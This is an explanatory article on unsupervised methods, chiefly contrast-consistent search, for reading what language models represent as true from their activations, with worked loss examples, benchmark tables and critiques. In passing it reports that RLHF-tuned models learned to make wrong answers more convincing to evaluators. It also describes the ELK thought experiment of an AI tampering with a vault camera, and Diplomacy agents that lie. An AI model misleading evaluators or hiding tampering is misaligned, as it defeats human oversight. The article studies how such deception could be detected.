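# Unsupervised discovery of latent knowledge in neural networks and its pitfalls

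## Why look for a model's knowledge without labels

A large language model is a neural network that picks up a great deal of information about the world while learning to predict text, but its output is an imperfect guide to how much. Information that a model carries internally but that its output may not report is called latent knowledge. Unsupervised discovery methods look for this knowledge in the numbers a network computes internally, or in how its answers relate to one another, without anyone first marking which statements are true. The subject took shape in AI safety research in 2021 and 2022, out of a worry about how people could check the answers of a system that outperforms them in some field, when they can neither simply trust the system nor work out the answers themselves.

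### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the network computes a vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, called an activation. Researchers usually take the activation at the last token because, in a model that works from left to right, only that activation can draw on the whole passage.

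A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from an activation. Most are linear. They multiply each number in the activation φ by a weight, add the results and a constant b, and apply the sigmoid function σ to the sum, which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The output is p = σ(θ·φ + b), where θ stands for the weights.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The text "Are cats mammals? Yes" produces (2, −1) at its last token, and "Are cats mammals? No" produces (−1, 1). A probe with weights 1 and 0.5 and no constant term gives the "Yes" text 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. It gives the "No" text −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0.38. If we treat these outputs as probabilities that each text is true, the probe correctly gives the "Yes" text the higher probability. The weights define a direction in activation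 space, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies.

Supervised and unsupervised probing differ in how they set the probe's weights. In supervised probing, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false and adjusts the weights until the probe's outputs match those labels. In unsupervised probing, the researcher has the same activations but no labels, so the weights have to satisfy some other criterion, such as spreading the activations as widely as possible or making the probe's outputs follow a rule of logic. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known unsupervised method, contrast-consistent search, which uses a rule of logic.

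Researchers still need labels to test whether an unsupervised method worked. They usually compare it with the supervised ceiling, which is the accuracy of a probe trained with true labels on the same activations. Burns and colleagues expect an unsupervised probe to succeed only where such a supervised probe would. In their tests on ten datasets and five models, all from before 2022, the ceiling averaged 83.7%. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate, after a correction for their tendency to favour one answer over the other. The gap suggests that the activations held information missing from the answers, though some of the gap may only reflect what the supervised probe learned about the task from its labels.

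Measuring accuracy requires a cut-off between "true" and "false", and an unsupervised probe may place that cut-off badly. Many experiments therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. For example, three true statements and three false ones make nine true-false pairs. If the true statement scores higher in eight of them, the AUROC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

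### How output and internal information come apart

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. People wrote that text, and it includes their mistakes. When a question touches on a popular misconception, the most likely continuation may well be the misconception, and a model that predicts text well will output it, even if the correct answer is available somewhere in its activations.

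Developers usually then tune the base model with human feedback, which introduces a different distortion. Raters score the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. Raters mostly favor true answers when they can check them, but when they can't, a false answer that looks right scores as well as a true one. Burns and colleagues attribute both problems to the training objective rather than to a lack of ability in the model, and they infer that scaling models up is unlikely to solve them.

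*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately human evaluators judged whether a model's outputs were correct, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the tuning stage just described. On question answering, the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% when the training reward was specific to the task, and from 40.8% to 48.2% with a more general reward. On programming, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. Evaluators accepted more wrong outputs as correct because those outputs had become more convincing, while the models had not become better at the tasks. This is good evidence that ratings can diverge from the truth, but it doesn't show whether the tuned models represented the right answers internally. Finding out requires examining their activations.

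In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared internal and output-based measures of knowledge in three open models from 2023 and 2024, using about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse is or who wrote a given book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and sorted them into correct and incorrect. They then measured knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect pairs, such as Paris and London for the capital of France, in which the correct answer scored higher. The scores came either from the probabilities the model assigned to its output or from a linear probe on its activations. The probe ranked answers better than every output-based score they tested, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong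 candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

The comparison slightly favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four kinds, while the output-based scores used no labels. But the training questions were about other facts, and knowing whom other people married doesn't reveal whom a particular person married. The facts must therefore have come from the model, and the labels can only have helped the probe find them.

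### Where labels fall short

Gekhman and colleagues could train a supervised probe because a public database lists spouses and authors. One could try the same approach everywhere by labeling many statements, training a probe on them, and using it as a truth detector. This can work well for ordinary facts.

Labels are human judgements, so if the people who supply them share a mistaken belief, the probe that fits the labels best will reproduce the mistake. Labels are also unavailable where a model's abilities exceed those of the people checking it, and these cases matter most for safety. In *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk on research at Google DeepMind, Varma (2024) said that as systems get stronger, it becomes easier to measure that they perform well than to find out why they do what they do. A developer may see that a plan scores highly but have no label for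 whether the model's explanation of the plan is honest.

One way around the lack of labels for hard questions is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training on easy questions with known answers and hoping the result carries over to hard ones. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the researcher has a base model, a set of easy examples with labels, and a set of hard examples without them. Easy-to-hard methods learn from the easy set, while unsupervised methods learn directly from the hard set and so don't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones. A probe trained with true labels for the hard set serves as the ceiling, but it is available only in a simulation because those labels would not exist in real use.

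Unsupervised methods are attractive because they don't need labels, but without labels it is hard to tell when they have failed, and so hard to trust them. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If the method fails, there are no labels to check its results against, and the failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

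### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard thought experiment. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera while the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal state. People therefore train a reporter, an extra component that takes this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using scenes simple enough to label with confidence. Two very different reporters fit those labels equally well. The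 direct translator reports what the AI has worked out, in human terms, while the human simulator reports what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only where the person would be fooled, and nobody has reliable labels for those cases.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference by comparing a world where the diamond is safe with one where somebody has stolen it and hacked the camera. The footage is identical, so the human simulator must give the same answer in both worlds, whatever the predictor has represented.

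Errors in the labels make matters worse. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the human labeller makes even an occasional mistake, training will favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator copies the mistake. Training without labels removes that incentive, which is an argument for it. But it does not by itself rule out the human simulator, since a representation of what people believe is useful for predicting what they write, which the network has learned to do.

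*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still uses this distinction to motivate a new training method. It holds that the gap between internal information and output is now an empirical matter and no longer purely theoretical. It cites the result of Burns and colleagues as part of the evidence, but researchers disagree about what that result shows. The ranking experiments in *Inside-Out* are stronger evidence that a gap exists, but they used labels, so they don't show that a method without labels would find the same information.

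### What counts as knowledge, and the bet on consistency

Labels have another problem that better experts would not fix. They mark whether a statement is true, but a probe for latent knowledge is supposed to detect whether the model represents the statement as true, and the model can be wrong. Suppose a network has absorbed the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The label for that claim is "false", but an accurate probe would output "true", so training on the label pushes the probe away from what the network represents as true. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) notes that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

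Farquhar and colleagues avoid the argument about whether a language model can know or believe anything. They care that something in the network's weights causes it to make consistently successful predictions, and that people would like access to it. In this working sense, knowledge is information in the network that supports those predictions.

Christiano and colleagues offer no formal definition either. Informally, they require that some feature of the network's computation correlate robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation be part of the reason the network predicts well. A successful probe establishes only the correlation. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but showing that the network uses it requires further experiments.

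A method that has neither labels nor a procedure for writing them needs another way to recognise truth. Burns and colleagues proposed using logical consistency. A clear-cut yes-or-no question has exactly one correct answer, so the probabilities that "Yes" is correct and that "No" is correct should add up to one. Replacing "Yes" with "No" at the end of a text changes whether the text is true, but seems to leave most of its other properties unchanged, such as whether it is long or mentions a film. If few other features in a network follow such rules, a search for a feature that does should find truth, or at least what the network represents as true.

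The central doubt is whether truth is one of only a few features that satisfy the consistency properties. Varma said that many features satisfy them and named this as the main challenge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model of internet text to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and adherents of various superstitions, because these beliefs help to predict what somebody will write next. Any reasonably coherent set of beliefs obeys the rule about negation. For example, changing the answer in a statement from "Yes" to "No" changes whether a committed astrologer would agree with the statement, just as it changes whether the statement is true.

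## Contrast-consistent search, step by step

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) turns the rule about negation into a number to minimize. It trains a linear probe on a trained language model's activations for a set of yes-or-no questions, without changing the model's weights. Burns and colleagues designed it to train the probe without using the correct answers or the model's own answers.

### From a question to two probabilities

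The procedure starts by writing each question twice, each time with a different answer attached, where exactly one of the two answers is correct. The two texts form a contrast pair. For the film review "I loved this movie", both texts ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, and one ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Some datasets, such as those that ask for the topic of a news article, have more than two possible answers. For these, Burns and colleagues paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one and listed them in random order as "choice 1" and "choice 2". They therefore used labels to build some of the questions, although the probe never received them.

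The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each. The two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the words, CCS normalizes the activations by subtracting the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation and the average "no" activation from every "no" activation.

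The probe uses the same weights θ and the same constant b for both normalized activations, φ⁺ for "yes" and φ⁻ for "no":

p⁺ = σ(θ·φ⁺ + b)

p⁻ = σ(θ·φ⁻ + b)

CCS treats p⁺ as the probability that the "yes" text is true and p⁻ as the probability that the "no" text is true. With random weights, these numbers are meaningless. Training has to make them meaningful using only the relationship between the two numbers in each pair.

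### The loss

Training adjusts θ and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. For each pair, the CCS loss is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The first output implies a probability of 0.9 that cats are mammals, and the second implies 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The consistency loss is the square of the difference, (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01. The confidence loss is the square of the smaller output, 0.2² = 0.04. The pair's loss is the sum of the two, 0.05, and the loss for a whole dataset is the average over its pairs.

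Either term alone could be minimized by a useless probe. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is perfectly consistent, since 0.5 = 1 − 0.5, but its output can't distinguish "yes" from "no". The confidence term penalizes this probe by adding 0.25 to the loss for every pair. With only the confidence term, a probe could reach zero loss by outputting 0 for every text, which labels both "yes" and "no" as false. The consistency term penalizes that probe by adding 1 for every pair.

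Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as a second law of logic, that every statement is either true or false. But the term also pushes the probe towards certainty on questions where the model has no clear answer. In an online comment, Burns agreed that the term "doesn't seem like quite what we want" and described CCS as more of a prototype than a tool ready for practical use.

To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two estimates of "yes". In the example, the average of 0.9 and 0.8 is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes". The average, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The sigmoid always rises with its input, and b is the same for both texts, so this condition reduces to θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) > 0. The answer therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing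 Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. A probe that gives 0.9 to the "yes" text and 0.7 to the "no" text still answers "yes", even though it rates both texts as probably true.

CCS doesn't require true and false texts to lie on opposite sides of a single boundary. When Fry and colleagues plotted the activations of a small version of Google's T5 model on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the line where the probe outputs 0.5 did not cleanly separate true texts from false ones. A CCS probe is better understood as a way to compare two answers to a question than as a way to judge whether a single sentence is true.

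Burns and colleagues trained each probe from random weights for 1,000 passes over the data. They repeated this ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels. The restarts matter because different starting points lead to different probes. When Fry and colleagues compared 20 CCS probes, the average cosine similarity between their directions was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. For GPT-Neo, a small model that processes text from left to right, the average was only 0.53.

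The loss is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Researchers can probe either one. On the reading questions, Fry and colleagues found that the encoder probe gave more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe. Confident outputs lower the loss, so a researcher without labels could easily pick the worse probe. Burns and colleagues themselves used the loss to choose between the encoder and decoder.

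### Which group is the true one

CCS sorts questions into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group should get the answer "yes". This sign ambiguity arises because reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p. In the example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is still 0.01, but the confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01, so the reversed probe has the lower loss even though it gives the wrong answer about whether cats are mammals. When the outputs for a pair add up to exactly one, the two probes have the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe learns the contrast between the activations but not which class is which.

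The accuracy figures for CCS depend on how the researcher decides which of the probe's two outputs means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. Choosing the higher one requires labels, and it keeps every score at or above 50%. For example, a probe that gets 70% of the questions wrong scores 70%.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter rule to set the probe's sign. It measures the probe's AUROC on labelled validation questions from the same source as the training questions, and reverses the probe if the result is below 0.5. The sign then stays fixed when the probe is tested on other kinds of questions, so a probe that points the wrong way on them gets a low score.

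A handful of questions with known answers would usually be enough to determine the sign, which is only one bit of information. But if only the easy questions have known answers, the researcher has to assume that the sign is the same for hard ones.

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to identify which group is true without using labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If the groups correspond to true and false, one of these statements is true and the other false, so "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, whichever one is true. The probe should therefore place this combined statement in the false group, which shows which group that is. Joining the statements with "or" gives a true statement, which identifies the true group. The proposal assumes that the model can evaluate such combinations, and Burns and colleagues offered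 it as possible in principle, without testing it.

Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023) tried this in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* and report that using conjunctions, statements joined by "and", made CCS fully unsupervised. The method works generally only if a probe treats combined statements the same way as simple ones. The forum post *CCS on compound sentences* tested something close to this on the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. It used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and asked whether two candidate answers were both correct, or whether one or the other was.

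Probes trained on single answers scored about 76% on single answers in both models and about 75% on "and" statements. On "or" statements they scored only 64% in Llama 2 and 61% in Llama 3, while supervised probes reached about 97% on everything. The post attributes the weak "or" results to ambiguity, since "or" can mean "at least one" or "exactly one". This ambiguity would not harm the repair, because when exactly one of two statements is true, the "or" statement is true in both senses.

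A score of 75% on conjunctions would probably be enough if the probe's sign were known to stay the same, since a researcher could repeat the test on many pairs and go with the majority. But probes with random weights scored between 55% and 65% in the same experiment. With the sign fixed beforehand, they should average 50%, so the post probably also counted the better of the two labellings for each dataset. In that case, a probe could reverse its sign between single answers and conjunctions without lowering its score, which would make the repair choose the wrong group. The experiment suggests that the probe's direction carries over to conjunctions in these models, but it doesn't show whether the sign does.

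The post also proposes adding conjunctions to the loss, through a term such as [p(A and B) − p(A)·p(B)]². A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would no longer have zero loss, because p(A and B) would be 0.5 while p(A)·p(B) would be 0.25. A reversed probe would also have a high loss, because it would rate a false conjunction as true while rating one of its parts as false. Burns thinks it reasonably likely that such constraints could replace the confidence term. However, the product formula is correct only for unrelated statements. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" tend to be true or false together, so multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure for the conjunction.

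### Accuracy on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models released between 2019 and 2021. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 have an encoder and a decoder. GPT-J is autoregressive, meaning it processes text from left to right. RoBERTa and DeBERTa have only an encoder and don't normally generate text. The ten datasets cover sentiment, news and encyclopedia topics, whether one sentence follows from another, story endings, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. The researchers took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, with equal numbers of each answer, and used 60% for training and 40% for testing. They phrased each task in about nine ways.

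The researchers compared CCS with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model the question without worked examples and taking the answer it assigns the higher probability. To correct for the models' bias towards one answer, they calibrated this baseline by moving the cut-off until half the predictions fell on each side. Half was the right proportion because they had balanced the datasets. Calibration raised the baseline's mean accuracy by 4.4 points. For RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the researchers first tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another and then derived an answer from that judgement.

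| Model | Calibrated zero-shot (%) | CCS (%) | Supervised ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |

The mean excludes T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions, which inflates its zero-shot score. Averaged over the other five models, CCS beats zero-shot prompting by four points and closes about a quarter of the gap to the supervised ceiling. Its accuracy also varies less with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points across phrasings of the same task, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot prompting.

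Burns and colleagues put the standard error of these averages at 0.8 points or less, so chance in the selection of questions is unlikely to explain a four-point gap. The choice of models matters more, since CCS gained 12.7 points on T5 but lost 2.2 on RoBERTa. Without T5, its average advantage across the other four models would be just under two points. The scoring rule also favours CCS, because its answers can be scored under the opposite labelling if that is more accurate, while a model's own "yes" always counts as "yes". The results are good evidence that one can often recover correct answers from activations without training on labels, but weaker evidence that CCS is the better way to get answers from a model.

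CCS performed poorly on autoregressive models. It fell 16 points short of the ceiling on GPT-J, and when Fry and colleagues ran it on GPT-Neo with five datasets, it reached 55.1% against a ceiling of 75.8%. In a replication of earlier work, Bashkansky and colleagues looked for the causes of this weakness and report improving CCS on such models. Size alone did not remove the problem, since CCS was still about 22 points below the ceiling on single answers with the two Llama models in the forum experiment, which are more than ten times as large as GPT-J.

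### Transfer between tasks

High accuracy on one dataset could come from something specific to that dataset, such as which of two answers is usually correct. Burns and colleagues therefore trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others, including ones with different answer words. On most datasets, the transferred probe was about as accurate as one trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, 0.6 points more than probes trained and tested on the same task. Burns and colleagues suspect that the activations for correct and incorrect answers differ especially strongly on easy tasks such as this one, which would make the direction easier to find there.

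A single probe can also serve many tasks. In the original experiments, training one probe on all ten datasets changed the mean accuracy by less than a percentage point, although it raised T0's accuracy from 77.6% to 84.8%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, repeated this comparison on the datasets each model could solve and found no significant loss of accuracy from using one probe instead of one per dataset. This supports the idea that the models have a direction related to correctness that is common to different tasks.

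The transfer test is more lenient than it looks. Burns and colleagues normalized each dataset separately, so the probe needs a batch of unlabeled texts from the new task before it can classify any of them. And if they scored these tests like the others, they chose the sign afresh for each test set, so a probe that was systematically wrong on a new task would have counted as a successful transfer. The result shows that the same line through activation space is informative on many tasks, but not that the same end of the line always corresponds to "true".

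### Training on very few pairs

CCS often works with little data. Burns and colleagues trained probes on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, averaging the results over 32 samples of each size. Accuracy improved with more pairs and varied widely between datasets, but for some models and datasets a single pair was enough for good accuracy. They infer that truth is a salient feature, meaning that the activations strongly separate true from false. Consistent with this, they could often find a similarly accurate direction by looking for the one along which the paired activations differ most.

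A single contrast pair can be enough to train a rough probe, even though it can't come close to determining all of the probe's thousands of weights. Training moves the weights roughly along the difference between the pair's two activations, because this makes the two outputs differ. If the difference between a right and a wrong answer points in a similar direction for most questions, a probe trained on one pair will also roughly separate right from wrong answers to most other questions.

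The method needs more data than "one pair" suggests. Normalization subtracts the average activation, and the average of a single activation is that activation, so one pair alone would leave only zeros. The averages had to come from a larger set of texts. The researchers also used the prompt phrasing with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, which they could identify only with labels. A few unlabelled pairs can thus be enough to find the direction if someone has already normalized the activations and chosen a good prompt.

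### When there is something to find

Burns and colleagues note that a model's activations can separate true texts from false ones only if the model is able to judge whether a text is true and does so while processing it. A model might be able to add 22 and 59 when asked for the sum, yet not do the addition when it reads "Is 22 + 59 = 237? No", because predicting the next word doesn't depend on it. The activations would then contain no judgment of truth for a probe to detect. CCS would still divide the questions into two groups, but on some other basis.

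Burns and colleagues say it is unclear when these conditions hold. Where labels exist, a supervised probe offers a partial check. If it also fails, the information is probably missing or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

Burns and colleagues also tested only questions with clear-cut answers, and none of the models had a reason to deceive anyone. As a harder case, they described agents that learn to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. Such an agent might keep track of whether it is lying without revealing this in its messages. They knew of no existing test for this kind of deception and proposed lie detection as a stress test for later work. They added that CCS might need changes to ensure it recovers whether a statement is true and not merely what the model says about it.

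## How contrast pairs and normalization shape the result

Before training begins, pairing and normalization already limit what an unsupervised probe can find. Neither step uses labels, but both rely on assumptions about the questions.

### What pairing cancels

The two halves of a contrast pair share the same question, so subtracting one activation from the other largely cancels the effects of the question's length, topic and style. The difference contains the effect of the answer word and anything that depends on how the answer combines with the question, including truth. For example, the answer "positive" is true after a favourable film review and false after a hostile one, so truth depends on both the answer and the review.

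Other properties also depend on the combination. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) found one in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of an event. The paired texts ended in "choice 1" and "choice 2". The direction with the strongest contrast separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For "A man cut in front of me in the long line", the option "I confronted him" scored 2.3 and "I smiled at him" scored −2.9. CCS had a median accuracy of only 55% on this dataset over 30 random starts. The direction with the second-strongest contrast was 70% accurate, so the activations did contain information about the correct answer.

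Schouten and Bloem also propose a way to detect this problem without labels. They score each direction by how much more the paired differences vary along it than the activations do. If the pairs isolate a single property, one score should be much higher than the rest. This happened for Amazon reviews, but COPA had two high scores, and in several other datasets no score clearly stood out. CCS depended most on its random starting weights in the datasets where the scores were closer together. Researchers can use the scores to detect that the pairs contain several contrasts, but not to identify which contrast is truth.

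### A toy model of normalization

A toy model shows what subtracting the averages does. Let u be the direction for the answer word and v the direction for truth, at right angles and each of length one. The number a is the strength of the answer word's effect, and t is +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 if "no" is correct. Leaving out whatever the two texts share, the activations are:

"yes" half: a·u + t·v

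"no" half: −a·u − t·v

The two activations in a contrast pair differ by 2a·u + 2t·v, where u is the direction for the answer word, v is the direction for truth, and t is 1 or −1. If a = 3, the answer word adds 6 along u to every difference, while truth adds only 2 or −2 along v.

Now suppose "yes" is correct for a share π of the questions. The average of t is then 2π − 1, so the average "yes" half is a·u + (2π − 1)·v. Subtracting it from each "yes" half removes u completely, because u contributes the same amount every time. The same happens in the "no" halves. The normalized difference is:

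2[t − (2π − 1)]·v

Only truth is left, but the subtraction may have weakened it. The variance of t is 4π(1 − π), and the difference doubles t, so the variance becomes 16π(1 − π). This equals 4 when half the correct answers are "yes" (π = 0.5) and 1.44 when 90% are (π = 0.9). When "yes" is always correct, the variance is 0, because truth contributes the same amount to every "yes" text, just as the answer word does, and normalization removes both.

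Variance matters because an unsupervised probe has to separate truth from other properties that differ between the paired texts. The PCA method uses the direction along which the paired differences vary most as its probe. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss in CCS also pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, even though CCS has no explicit variance term. In the toy model, a competing property with a variance of 2 would vary less than truth on balanced questions but more when 90% of the answers are "yes".

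### The assumption of balanced questions

Normalization also sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no", because the constant b has no effect on the answers. CCS outputs "yes" when a pair's difference lies further along the probe's direction than the average difference. This cut-off works well when about half the correct answers are "yes".

When the answer to 90% of the questions is "yes", the normalized differences in the toy model are 0.4 for those questions and −3.6 for the others. The signs are still correct, but 0.4 is so close to zero that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 would give about 34% of the "yes" questions the wrong sign. Overall accuracy would then be 69%, even though the probe has exactly the right direction. Answering "yes" every time would score 90%. On balanced questions, accuracy with the same noise would be about 98%.

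Burns and colleagues used labels to balance their datasets. When each question has two candidate answers, listing them in random order gives a similar balance without labels, since "choice 1" will then be correct about half the time. Ordinary yes-or-no questions have no order to shuffle, and in a set of safety questions such as "Did the agent delete the log?", the correct answer might be "no" almost every time. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised elicitation methods against several realistic difficulties and found none that was reliable on all of them.

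### Can the answer word survive?

An early objection to CCS was that normalization may not guarantee that the probe finds a truth-like feature. Suppose a feature in the network is +1 when a text ends in "yes" and −1 when it ends in "no", with the signs reversed in a small share of cases. Subtracting the average for each answer word does not change the signs, so a probe could still recover the answer word most of the time.

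We can add this to the toy model by reversing the answer word's contribution, a·u, in a share p of the pairs. If p is 5%, the average contribution to a "yes" half is 0.9a. Subtracting this average leaves 0.1a in 95% of the "yes" halves and −1.9a in the other 5%. The "no" halves have the opposite values, so the sign still identifies the answer word in 95% of the texts. A linear probe with large enough weights could turn these values into confident, consistent probabilities and so achieve a low CCS loss. The objection is correct that normalization fully removes an effect only if it is constant.

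How much this matters depends on how strong the remaining answer-word feature is. Its variance in the paired differences is 16a²p(1 − p), where a is its original effect relative to that of truth and p is the share of pairs in which it reverses. When p is 5%, the variance is 0.76a², which exceeds truth's variance of 4 on balanced questions only if a is greater than about 2.3. For a = 1, the formula is the same as the one for truth, with p in place of π. Normalization therefore weakens an answer-word feature that reverses in 5% of pairs just as it weakens truth on a set where 95% of the correct answers are "yes".

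This calculation assumes that both halves of a pair reverse together. If they reversed independently, some pairs would get two high or two low probabilities, which the consistency loss penalizes.

The accuracy figures also show that the objection can explain at most some of the original results. A probe that mostly detects the answer word would answer "yes" to nearly every question and score about 50% on a balanced test. It could not have produced the 82.1% that CCS averaged on UnifiedQA, though it might explain the results on some of the datasets where CCS does little better than chance.

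Nonlinear probes carry a greater risk because they could combine several unreliable answer-word features into a more reliable one. EleutherAI warns of a related problem with O-LEACE, its method for erasing a known property from activations. O-LEACE uses the property's true value to decide how to change each activation, which removes the information a linear method could extract but can increase what a nonlinear method could extract. Normalization in CCS similarly uses the known answer word to decide which average to subtract.

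### Answer words and where to read them

With fixed answer words such as "yes" and "no", every pair contains the same change of wording, and subtracting the averages can remove its typical effect. Some datasets in the original experiments have whole sentences as answers, such as the proposed solutions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The two halves of a pair can then differ in length, vocabulary and tone in ways that vary from question to question, and normalization removes only the average difference. The COPA result suggests that fixed answer words don't fully solve this, because "choice 1" still refers to a sentence with its own content.

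The results also depend on which token the activations come from. Schouten and Bloem compared activations at the answer word with those at the full stop after it, in layer 16 of Llama 2. The table gives the accuracy of the PCA method and the median accuracy of CCS over 30 random starts. In SNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | CCS, answer word (%) | CCS, full stop (%) | PCA, answer word (%) | PCA, full stop (%) |
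|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries of cities | 99 | 98 | 99 | 51 |
| Comparisons | 100 | 92 | 100 | 56 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 93 | 94 | 53 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| SNLI | 86 | 85 | 77 | 81 |

On the first three datasets, taking the activations one token later, at the full stop, reduced the PCA method to near-chance accuracy, while CCS lost at most eight points. The activations there still contained information about truth, since the direction with the second-largest variance was 97% accurate for cities and 92% accurate for Amazon reviews. Some other property now accounted for the most variance. Schouten and Bloem suggest that the PCA method had picked a direction along which the activations vary a lot whether or not the paired texts differ in the intended way.

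Burns and colleagues moved the answer word much further from the token whose activation they read. They put "positive" or "negative" in a sentence about a review's sentiment, placed that sentence before the review, and still read the last token. CCS reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews, compared with about 94% in the usual format. However, the new test used DeBERTa as originally trained, while the 94% came from the tuned version in the main experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the answer word. The result does show that CCS can work when the answer word is far from the end, at least for an easy task and a model whose last token can draw on the entire text.

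### Templates, datasets and scale

Burns and colleagues usually trained each probe on all of a dataset's prompt templates together but normalized each template separately. In the toy model, suppose one template puts "positive" in the first half of the pair and another puts it in the second, so that a is 3 for one and −3 for the other. If the two templates are equally common, their contributions to a shared average cancel, and subtracting that average removes none of the answer word's effect. The differences then have a variance of 36 along u and, on balanced questions, only 4 along v, so an unsupervised probe would probably learn to distinguish the templates. Normalizing separately avoids this because subtracting each template's own average removes the effect from both.

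Training one probe on all ten datasets barely changed the mean accuracy, but it helped some models and hurt others. CCS rose from 82.1% to 84.8% on UnifiedQA and from 71.5% to 72.7% on T5, but fell from 62.1% to 60.1% on RoBERTa and from 78.5% to 77.1% on DeBERTa. On T5, the standard deviation across phrasings also doubled, from 3 to 6 points, so more varied data doesn't reliably make a probe less sensitive to wording. VINC-S, a later method from EleutherAI, addresses wording more directly by also requiring a probe to give paraphrases roughly the same probability of being true.

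Normalizing datasets separately weakens the truth signal when they are unbalanced in opposite directions. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of one dataset and 10% of another of the same size, and both use the same template. Normalizing each one separately reduces the variance of the truth signal to 1.44 in both. Normalizing them together would keep it at 4, because the combined set is balanced. But any difference in how the two datasets affect the paired activations would also remain, and the probe might learn to tell the datasets apart instead.

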